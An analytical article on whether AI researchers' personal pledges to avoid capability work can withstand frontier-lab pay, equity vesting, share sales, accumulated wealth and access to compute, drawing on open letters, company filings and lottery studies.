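# How pay, equity and career alternatives affect AI researchers' pledges to avoid capability work

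## Restraint pledges and the conditions for keeping one

A restraint pledge is an individual researcher's promise not to do some kind of work. In artificial intelligence (AI), that work is capability work, which is research or engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, rather than safer or better understood. Such pledges attract interest because some of the people who build the most capable systems think those systems could do enormous harm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

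Hubinger works at a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are others. These companies want to hire the same people who might make a restraint pledge, and they offer high pay to attract them. Signers therefore have to keep their pledge while jobs doing the work it forbids remain available to them. Economists call a person's best alternative to a given course their outside option. A good outside option helps most employees because it lets them leave a bad employer. But when the tempting option is capability work, a better job makes the pledge harder to keep.

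Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, is clearly capability work, but much else is arguable. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI maintain that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models mostly seem to follow users' intentions better. A researcher who accepts this can describe many capability projects as safety projects, and so gradually stop keeping a loosely worded pledge without ever feeling that they broke it.

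### Promises and appeals

People use the word "pledge" for commitments that demand quite different things. In a personal promise, a researcher commits to refusing certain work whatever anyone else does. A conditional pledge takes effect only when a stated number of other people have made it too. In a public appeal, the signers ask a government or an employer to act but commit to nothing about their own work. If a signer could break the pledge just by continuing to do their job, it is a promise rather than an appeal.

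The two best-known recent texts are both appeals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 (Nolan 2025, *Fortune*). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) reproduces the statement, which is one sentence long. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter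 #65*, 50,000 people had signed.

Only governments can impose a prohibition, so a signer who trains models for a living can continue until one takes effect without contradicting what they signed. At least one signer did continue. Leo Gao signed as a member of technical staff at OpenAI and still held that post the following July, when he signed a second appeal.

That second appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, and 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies soon signed it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed it, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The signers warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical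 and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signers do not pledge to stop, slow down or change jobs.

The signers include senior leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman). The company blog SmarterX also lists Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list saved on launch day, when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the total had passed 1,300.

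Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by headcounts from LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those headcounts include non-research staff such as lawyers and recruiters, so the percentages are weak evidence of what share of researchers signed.

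A signature on this list probably shows very little willingness to give anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the appeal, so most signers were agreeing in public with their own employer. Nearly a quarter of the names on the launch-day copy (267) were anonymous, which suggests that some signers still saw a risk, though they may just have preferred privacy. Most signers also did not want what a restraint pledge would deliver. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Mowshowitz thinks the drafters chose their words well because people who believe the time to slow down has not come, or may never come, can still support building the means to do it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which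 has long warned of extinction from AI, called the result "softpedaling". Both can be right, since the drafters got a thousand signatures by asking signers to give up almost nothing.

Gao's comment beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* partly explains why lab employees write appeals rather than promises. He wrote that going slower would help, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Appeals to employers follow the same pattern. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter on military uses of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) described the letter as a test of whether staff could persuade their companies to adopt red lines like Anthropic's.

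### How few personal promises there are

There appears to be no public text in which a group of AI researchers personally promise to stay out of capability work. Individuals may have made such promises privately or in old, little-read forum posts, but there is no list of signers whom anyone could follow up five years later.

In May 2026 a LessWrong contributor proposed a conditional pledge under which lab researchers would stop capability work for some months if enough of their peers agreed to do the same. The post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, is a request for feedback and has no signers. Some researchers seem to have a similar condition in mind. One person doing capability work at Anthropic wrote, in a comment on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, that they would "probably quit for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of people at other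 labs felt the same way. They did not believe this was the case, and they stayed.

Individuals have made personal pledges about related kinds of work. In 2018, some 2,400 people pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the building, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). This is a full restraint pledge, but it concerns weapons, and presumably few of the signers had a lucrative weapons job to turn down. More than 150 scientists who design proteins with AI have also committed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for hazardous molecules, and to disclose the risks of their research (*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*). These commitments limit how the scientists work but leave them free to make the tools more powerful.

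Some people refuse capability work without having pledged to avoid it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, and said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He urged researchers at other labs to ask themselves whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

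This scarcity makes it hard to tell whether restraint pledges hold up when money is at stake. There are no signers, so nobody can compute the share who kept their word. The evidence has to come from experiments on promise-keeping, pledges in other fields and individual departures. Departures are a skewed sample because newspapers cover researchers who resign in public. There is no record of researchers who quietly never apply to a frontier lab, or of those who resolve to stay away and then take the job.

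### The keeping condition

With so little direct evidence, it helps to be exact about what a signer is weighing. Suppose a signer can put every consideration on one scale, in dollar equivalents: the sum of money that would matter to them as much as the thing itself does. By their own lights, they are better off keeping the pledge than breaking it as long as

P + R + S + (1 − r)H ≥ G

This inequality is the keeping condition. G is the gain from breaking the pledge, which covers whatever salary, equity, computing power and standing the capability job offers beyond the best job the pledge allows. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested (become his own), and he still held equity in OpenAI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. G includes the Anthropic equity he gave up by leaving, but not the OpenAI equity, which he kept either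 way. Axios also noted that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested, which would have made G smaller for them when they left.

The terms on the left are the reasons to keep the pledge. P is the discomfort of breaking one's word, which a signer would feel even if nobody else found out. R is the loss of reputation. It depends on other people knowing both that the pledge exists and that the signer broke it, so R is close to zero for an anonymous signer. S is any penalty, such as forfeiting money put up in advance. An ordinary signed statement carries no penalty, so S is usually zero.

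In the last term, (1 − r)H, H is the weight the signer puts on the harm that their own capability work would do. The replaced share, r, is the fraction of that work that others would do anyway if the signer refused. Refusing averts only the remaining fraction of the harm, 1 − r, so the signer can count all of H only if nobody would replace any of the work. Estimating r is hard, and the inequality uses the signer's own estimate, whether or not it is sound.

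In an illustrative case, a signer has P = $0.3 million, R = $0.2 million, S = 0 and H = $1 million, and a frontier lab makes an offer worth G = $1.15 million more than the signer's present job. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from any survey.

| Replaced share r | (1 − r)H | Total for keeping | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00m | $1.50m | $1.15m | keeps |
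| 0.35 | $0.65m | $1.15m | $1.15m | just keeps |
| 0.8 | $0.20m | $0.70m | $1.15m | breaks |
| 1 | $0 | $0.50m | $1.15m | breaks |

The offer, the signer's conscience and their view of how dangerous the work is are the same in every row. The pledge fails only because the signer comes to believe that others would do most of the work. The break-even point is r = 1 − (G − P − R − S)/H, which is 0.35 here.

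At r = 0.8, the signer is $0.45 million short. A penalty of that size would close the gap, as would an equal raise in the job the pledge allows, because S and G count in full. Persuading the signer that the work is more dangerous is far less effective. Each extra dollar of H adds only 20 cents, so H would have to rise from $1 million to $3.25 million to close the same gap. Warnings about AI risk, which make up most of the appeals, should therefore have the least effect on the people who are most convinced that they are replaceable.

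Coxon does not fit this scheme well. He had made no promise, so P was zero and he could not lose reputation by breaking one. For him the inequality reduces to (1 − r)H ≥ G. Either he gave the harm a very large weight, or he thought he would be hard to replace, or he acted for reasons the inequality does not include.

### What the inequality leaves out

One such ground is publicity. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, by Axios' count, and two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of it. If a refusal alarms voters or legislators, it does good that hiring a replacement can't undo. But this applies mainly to people who resign publicly, and much less to someone who turns down a recruiter's email because of a pledge made three years ago.

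The effect of refusing also depends on who the replacement is. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the label SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to argue against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the argument as saying that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that survival may then depend on careful companies having a lead they can use to work on safety. If careful people quit and less careful ones overtake them, the refusal has made things worse. In the terms used here, r is above 1 and (1 − r)H is negative, so the signer's concern about harm becomes a reason to break the pledge. The Anthropic commenter who would quit only if others did too reasoned similarly, counting the acceleration their work caused as a harm but judging the work probably good on net because it gave Anthropic more influence.

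Alexander's critics mostly deny that replacement settles the matter. Mowshowitz, who does not consider himself a deontologist (someone who judges acts by duties more than by results), still thinks that building something that might kill everyone is wrong by deontological standards, and that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) appeals to the Golden Rule and to Kant, arguing that people should act towards others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He is criticising the labs' plan to race ahead, but the rule applies equally to a researcher with a job offer. If everyone in that position refused, nobody would be left to take the job. A researcher who follows the rule therefore reasons as though r were 0, whatever the labour market is like, and keeps the pledge in every row of the example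 table above.

The inequality also leaves out time. It describes one decision about one offer, but a pledge-keeper faces new offers every year, and a single lapse ends the pledge. If a signer had a 90 percent chance of keeping the pledge in any given year, and the years were independent, the chance of keeping it for five years would be about 59 percent. The terms of the inequality also change over time, since guilt may fade or a former colleague may get rich. H and r are beliefs, and a person who badly wants G has a motive to revise them.

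Finally, some people do not treat a promise as something with a price. No finite P describes them, because a signer with a finite P, however large, gives way once G is big enough. It is unknown how many researchers are like this, and it is hard to find out by asking, because a signer who has never had a serious offer can sincerely say that no sum would move them without that ever having been tested.

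## Pay and equity that a pledge-keeper gives up

Company accounts allow a rough estimate of G, the term in the keeping condition for the gain from breaking the pledge. Excluding the few stars whom companies court individually, researchers seem to earn about a million dollars a year more at a frontier lab than outside one. Much of that difference is company stock, so its value to each person depends on when they joined, how much of the stock they already own and whether they can sell it.

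### What frontier labs pay

Anthropic published its accounts ahead of its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. It spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). A full year at that rate comes to about $1.28 million per employee.

That average includes recruiters and lawyers, who probably earn less than researchers. It also measures the company's cost, which can differ a lot from what staff eventually receive. Under accounting rules, companies generally value a stock award on the day they grant it. If the share price then triples, the employee's award triples in value, but the recorded cost stays the same.

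According to the filings, Anthropic employees also held options on 1.77 billion shares, plus 1.03 billion restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has worked long enough. EconoTimes calculated in *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) that the two together came to about $232.5 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

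Hardly anyone at Anthropic is likely to own the average amount, because the equity is spread so unevenly. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites Hill.com's estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that CNBC counted at least 400 early hires at or above $100 million. Anthropic disclosed only totals, so both sets of figures are outsiders' estimates. Since 2,800 people are 53 percent of the staff, the median employee had around $10 million even at the top of Hill.com's range, which is less than a quarter of the mean. The exercise price that employees must pay to use their options matters much less. It averaged $2.91, and subtracting it lowers the mean only to about $42.9 million.

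Much of the pool had also not vested by the day of the listing, including all of the restricted stock units (worth about $85 billion at the offer price) and possibly some of the options.

Neither average measures G directly. An employee who joined in 2022 and quits today keeps whatever has vested, so most of a $100 million fortune may not affect the decision. A researcher who gets an offer today would receive stock at today's price and can't get the gains the 2022 hires made. For both, G is the pay and stock they would earn from now on by joining or staying, minus what they would earn elsewhere. The employee's G also includes the unvested stock they would forfeit.

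OpenAI's figures suggest a similar annual sum. Its stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Salaries are additional and start above $200,000 for many roles. Google's average stock compensation before it went public was about a quarter of a million dollars, adjusted for inflation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* notes that the OpenAI figure uses projections for 2025 and that the company expected its compensation costs to rise by $3 billion a year until 2030.

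These company-wide means have the same weakness as Anthropic's. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that research scientists get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million at a startup in its fourth major funding round. If such a grant vests over four years, it adds $0.5 million to $1 million a year to a salary. An ordinary researcher at a leading private lab therefore probably earns between $0.7 million and $1.7 million a year. The estimate of a million-dollar gap comes from the middle of that range.

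Meta's offers in 2025 were much higher, though their size is disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that Altman was being dishonest, that only a few people in senior posts had offers on that scale, and that the sums combined several kinds of pay. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesman rejected that description.

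Both sides had reasons to distort the number. Altman may have wanted Meta to look desperate, and Bosworth had to reassure colleagues who had received no such offers. But part of the dispute is probably about what to count. Stock that arrives over several years, some of it only if the company meets targets, has no single value on the day of the offer. The Decoder describes the packages for top employees as worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is reasonable given the unclear record. Such offers went to a small number of people, so they are weak evidence about G for anyone else.

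Even very large pay packages do not always keep researchers from leaving. Kabir reports that one researcher left Meta in September 2026, a year after the company recruited them with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If the stock vested over several years, as it usually does, the researcher gave up most of it.

Pay for leading researchers in China is now in the same range as the American averages. Recruiters say that specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance's Seed team, DeepSeek or Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) routinely get 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more a year in cash and equity, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). For senior DeepSeek researchers, offers below 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) are no longer competitive. These are top salaries, so they should be compared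 with the pay of leading American researchers rather than the average for all staff. Recruiters also earn more when salaries rise, so their figures may be slightly high. Still, a Chinese researcher who pledged to avoid capability work would face a financial temptation of about the same size as an American would.

### Pay in the jobs a pledge allows

Salaries outside the labs are much lower, though they vary widely, and none of the employers below grants stock. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, advertised technical posts in 2025 at roughly $250,000 to $450,000, which is close to the top of the nonprofit market. The UK government's AI Security Institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, or about $85,000 to $190,000. Scientists on the ordinary US federal pay scale could earn at most $195,200 in 2025, which limits what the government's own AI testing centre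 can offer. In American universities, an assistant professor of computer science typically earns somewhat over $100,000 for a nine-month year, while the US National Institutes of Health set its minimum for new postdoctoral researchers at about $62,000.

A salary of $150,000 is a fair middle value for such jobs. Rounding Anthropic's average up to $1.3 million gives a gap of $1.15 million a year, or $4.6 million over four years. The illustrative case in the first section used $1.15 million for the whole of G, so G is four times as large for a signer who looks four years ahead. The harm they weigh may also grow with each year of capability work. But the discomfort of breaking their word, P, and the loss of reputation, R, would probably not grow fourfold, because the signer breaks the pledge only once. P and R therefore offset a smaller share of G the longer the job would last.

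How much money a signer gives up also depends on what they promised. Frontier labs also employ safety researchers and appear to pay them about as much as capability researchers. If a pledge forbids only capability work and a lab will hire the signer for safety research, the signer gives up little money. If the pledge rules out frontier labs altogether, the signer gives up the full gap of $1.15 million a year. The narrower pledge is also easier to break, because a signer who already works at a lab can do so without changing employers.

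### Vesting and the date of leaving

How much stock an employee keeps after leaving a lab depends heavily on when they leave. A lab typically grants stock when someone joins, but the employee owns none of it until it vests. Under a common schedule, a quarter of the grant vests after twelve months, and the rest vests in equal monthly parts over the next three years. The twelve-month mark is called the cliff, because anyone who leaves before it gets none of the grant.

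Suppose a $4.8 million grant has a one-year cliff, so an employee who leaves after eleven months forfeits all of it. One who leaves a month later keeps $1.2 million, and each month after that adds $100,000. A researcher who decides in month eleven to leave on principle can therefore keep $1.2 million by waiting a few weeks. Most would wait, but Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before what must have been a six-month cliff.

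Competition for staff has been shortening vesting cliffs. OpenAI told employees in December 2025 that it would drop its six-month cliff, the Wall Street Journal reported. The change makes it easier to recruit people who worry that a new job may not last. It also lets a new hire who has second thoughts about capability work leave within the first six months without losing a first block of stock.

After the cliff, the cost of leaving depends on the share price as well as the date. If the price triples, the value of the unvested part of the grant triples too, and the employee in the example loses $300,000 for every month they leave early. The temptation to stay grows even without a new offer. Many technology companies also make further grants each year, so an employee rarely reaches a date when leaving costs nothing.

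Many companies give departing employees a limited time, often 90 days, to exercise vested options before they lapse. Buying 100,000 shares at Anthropic's average exercise price would cost $291,000, and those shares would be worth $8.3 million at the offer price. The employee could owe tax on the difference before they are free to sell enough shares to pay it.

### Tender offers

Vested stock in a private company is hard to turn into cash because there is no public market for it. Companies deal with this through tender offers, which are organised sales in which staff can sell shares to investors or to the company. The company sets the price, decides who is eligible and usually caps how much each person may sell. Eligible staff choose whether to take part.

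Anthropic planned a sale of employee shares in early 2026, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) first reported in February. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, outside investors would buy the shares, and current and former employees could sell if they had at least a year's service. Someone who had worked there for a year could therefore leave before the sale without losing the chance to sell.

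OpenAI's October 2025 sale was larger, at $6.6 billion. More than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. So the average seller received about $11 million. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, and many were selling for the first time.

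In an earlier sale, in late 2024, OpenAI treated former employees worse than current ones. Fortune (2024) reported that eligible current employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million, though they might sell more if few others took part. A former employee with $10 million of vested stock still owned all of it, but might have to wait for a later sale to cash out up to $8 million. This delay matters almost as much as a loss to someone planning to live on savings while doing low-paid safety research.

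### Restrictions after a listing

A stock market listing lets staff sell shares on any weekday instead of waiting for occasional tender offers, but they usually cannot sell all their shares immediately. Before a listing, employees and early investors sign lock-up agreements, promising not to sell for a set period, because many sales at once could push down the price.

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. According to Fore, directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, and employees can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day allowance at up to 315 million shares. Other restricted shares become eligible for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and more do so after each earnings report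 until every holder is free to sell.

The staff allowance covers both current and former employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). An employee who resigned the day after the listing would forfeit their unvested stock but could apparently sell the vested part on the same timetable as colleagues who stayed. A lock-up therefore delays the money but, unlike vesting, doesn't reward anyone for staying.

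The delay does expose holders to the share price, which swung widely in Anthropic's first weeks of trading. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $81.91 on 24 November, below the $83 offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). It fell to a low of $73.85 that week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By 4 December it was at $91.88, after rising 11 percent in a single session (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). A holding worth $10 million at the offer price was worth $8.9 million at the low and $12.8 million at the 30 November close. An employee who wants to be sure they can afford to leave therefore has good reason to wait until they have sold some of their shares.

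### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Researchers who quit to keep a pledge normally keep their vested stock, but for some time OpenAI's exit terms appeared to put it at risk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke it, risked losing all their vested equity. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to decide whether to sign.

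Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned that April because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign. He wrote afterwards on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up had probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause, which he said he had not known about. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and were signed by senior executives, including Altman. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released most former employees from the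 promise not to criticise it.

He lost nothing in the end, but he expected to lose nearly everything when he made his choice. Many other employees had left OpenAI in those years without complaining in public, and the terms became widely known only after a reporter wrote about leaked documents. The clause seems to have kept people quiet for years, although the company says it never enforced it.

The terms penalised speech rather than refusal to do capability work, and an employee could satisfy them by leaving silently. A lab that wanted to keep its researchers could apply similar terms to people who leave for a rival or join a campaign. In the keeping condition, such a clause raises G by the full value of the stock a person has already earned, which for an early employee could be many times their annual pay.

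### How wealth changes the decision

High pay also makes a pledge easier to keep over time, because people who have already made a fortune can afford to turn down more money. Economists often model this with log utility, which assumes that equal percentage increases in wealth matter equally. Going from $1 million to $2 million is then worth as much as going from $40 million to $80 million.

Suppose a researcher can work for four years at a frontier lab for $1.3 million a year or elsewhere for $150,000 a year. Ignoring tax and living costs, the lab job pays $5.2 million in total and the other pays $0.6 million. The gain in log utility from taking the lab job is ln(6.2/1.6), or 1.35, for someone who starts with $1 million, and ln(45.2/40.6), or 0.11, for someone who starts with $40 million.

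| Starting wealth | After four years at $150,000 | After four years at $1.3m | Gain from the lab job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $1.6m | $6.2m | 1.35 |
| $10m | $10.6m | $15.2m | 0.36 |
| $40m | $40.6m | $45.2m | 0.11 |
| $100m | $100.6m | $105.2m | 0.04 |

The offer is $4.6 million better in every row, but it is worth about twelve times as much to the person with $1 million as to the person with $40 million. Suppose a signer's reasons for keeping the pledge add up to 0.3 on this scale, a value chosen arbitrarily. With $1 million in savings, the signer would break the pledge for any gain above about $0.56 million. With $40 million, it would take a gain of more than $14.2 million. The signer would start turning down the $4.6 million at a starting wealth of about $12.5 million, slightly more than the median Anthropic employee seems to have had at the listing.

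Better pay outside the labs most helps researchers with the least savings. If the job the pledge permits paid $450,000, the top of METR's range, the figure in the first row would fall from 1.35 to 0.80.

The model leaves out several things that increase what a rich signer gives up. Restricted stock units at Anthropic averaged about $16 million per employee at the offer price, and employees who leave forfeit any that haven't vested. An employee with $40 million in vested stock who would forfeit another $16 million gives up 0.33 from the forfeited stock alone, three times the 0.11 in the table. Most of the employee's wealth may also be in stock they can't sell yet. If they count only the 10 percent they could sell on the first day, they have $4 million, and the lab job is worth 0.69 to them.

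Another assumption in the model is that people want money for themselves. Somebody who plans to give most of it away may value the last million dollars almost as much as the first, because a charity can use either. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, as Fore reports. For a researcher with such plans, G stays near its full dollar value however rich they become. Breaking the pledge to avoid capability work can even look generous to them, because the money could help AI safety.

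Kokotajlo's decision suggests how strongly non-financial motives can weigh against money. If $1.7 million was 85 percent of his family's wealth, he was prepared to fall from about $2 million to $0.3 million, a loss of 1.9 in log utility. That is more than the gain in the first row of the table. This figure somewhat overstates his sacrifice, since he could expect to earn a living afterwards and could not be certain that OpenAI would carry out the threat. Even so, some people of modest means will accept losses that the model predicts only the wealthy would accept.

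### Evidence from lottery winners

Lotteries offer the cleanest test of whether wealth makes pay matter less to people, because chance decides who gets the money. David Cesarini and colleagues followed Swedish lottery players in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). Winners' annual earnings fell by roughly 1 percent of the prize. The fall came quickly and lasted, and it was similar across sex, age and education.

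Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a stronger effect among American lottery winners, in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*. They converted the prize into an equivalent yearly income, and each extra dollar of it lowered a household's earnings by about 50 cents. Higher-income households cut their earnings more.

A lab employee's $40 million is far more than most winners received, so applying these results gives only a rough answer. The Swedish estimate implies earning about $0.4 million a year less. If the fortune yields 4 percent, or $1.6 million a year, the American estimate implies earning about $0.8 million a year less. Moving from the lab to a $150,000 job means earning $1.15 million less, which is a larger drop than either estimate implies for the average person. But an average effect of this size could mean that something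 like half of such employees leave and the rest carry on as before.

AI researchers may respond less to wealth than lottery winners do. Many enjoy the work, and those who got rich from a lab's stock chose that lab and stayed as its value rose, whereas lottery winners did not have to choose or keep a particular job to get their money. On the other hand, a winner who cuts back on work mostly gains free time, while a pledge-keeper can go on doing research they consider more worthwhile. The lottery studies support the claim that wealth weakens the pull of a high salary, but they do not measure how many people would use that freedom to keep a promise.

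### What lab staff have done with their shares

A better test would follow lab employees after they sell stock. OpenAI's October 2025 sale gave about 600 people an average of $11 million each. According to the table, that is enough to cut the pull of a lab salary by nearly three quarters compared with someone who has $1 million. Researchers could compare the share of these sellers who left over the next year with the share who left among colleagues who had not yet reached the two-year mark, though longer-serving staff may differ in other ways. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

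Anthropic listed too recently to show whether employees leave once they can sell their shares. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question in The Information on the day of the listing, but no count of departures seemed to have appeared by early December. By then, employees had been able to sell only a tenth of their holdings. Any wave of departures is more likely after the 2026 results, when they can sell another 35 percent. Anthropic has shown some concern about how far money motivates its recruits, and it asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

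In the tender earlier in 2026, many Anthropic employees declined to sell at the $350 billion valuation, according to Smalera (2026), writing for a firm that trades shares in private companies. Within about a month of the sale's close, their shares had roughly tripled in value, judging by private-market prices. An employee who kept $2 million of stock would then have had about $6 million on paper.

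The refusals suggest that these employees did not urgently need cash. They could afford not to sell at a $350 billion valuation, so at least some could probably have afforded a lower salary too. The refusals don't show that they cared little about money, because some may have held on in the correct expectation that the price would rise. Others may have wanted to postpone tax or give their shares away later. The source also gives no figure for "many", and a firm that profits from private share trading has some interest in a story about staff who were right to wait.

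The refusals aren't evidence that these people wanted to stay at Anthropic, since former employees could also keep their shares. But keeping the stock gives a person a stake in the company's success. A researcher who quits, promises to do no more capability work and still has most of their savings in Anthropic stock gets richer when former colleagues build a more capable model that sells well. Even while keeping the promise, they may find it harder to want those colleagues to stop.

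## Compute, career standing and visas

G, the gain from breaking a pledge, also includes things a researcher cannot buy with savings. A frontier lab gives its staff enormous computing power (compute) and models that nobody outside the lab can use. Some foreign researchers also depend on the job for their right to stay in the country.

### The compute gap

Researchers outside the labs can pay to use a finished model, but they cannot train one of the same size or experiment with how the lab trains it. Most see a model only once it is on sale, and they don't see the lab's internal results, including failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. An outsider who wants to know when in training a dangerous behaviour first appeared will often have only the final version to study.

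Chips are the easiest part of this gap to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had the most, about 1.74 million, with a plausible range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. SpaceXAI had the least, about 615,000. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and doing research and training, so about 870,000 H100-equivalents went to research and training.

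University researchers have far less compute. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that run most AI work) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, so its research compute came to roughly 220 H100-equivalents per employee, including those who did no research. Large training runs take up much of the fleet, so no individual has 220 chips to themselves all year. However, the GPUs academics use are also often older and slower than an H100.

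Public clusters are larger, but thousands of people share them. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, the largest national centre for open science funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), had about 1,000 GPUs (Stanzione, 2026, *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*). Britain's most powerful machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 (ITPro, *Inside Isambard-AI*). JUPITER in Germany, the European Union's largest public supercomputer, has about 24,000.

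| User | AI chips (approximate) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and training only | 870,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,400 |
| TACC, US | 1,000 |
| Typical academic | 4 |

The ratios are rough because the first row is in H100-equivalents and the others are counts of actual chips. The first row's figure is also a year old, and OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the two years before that.

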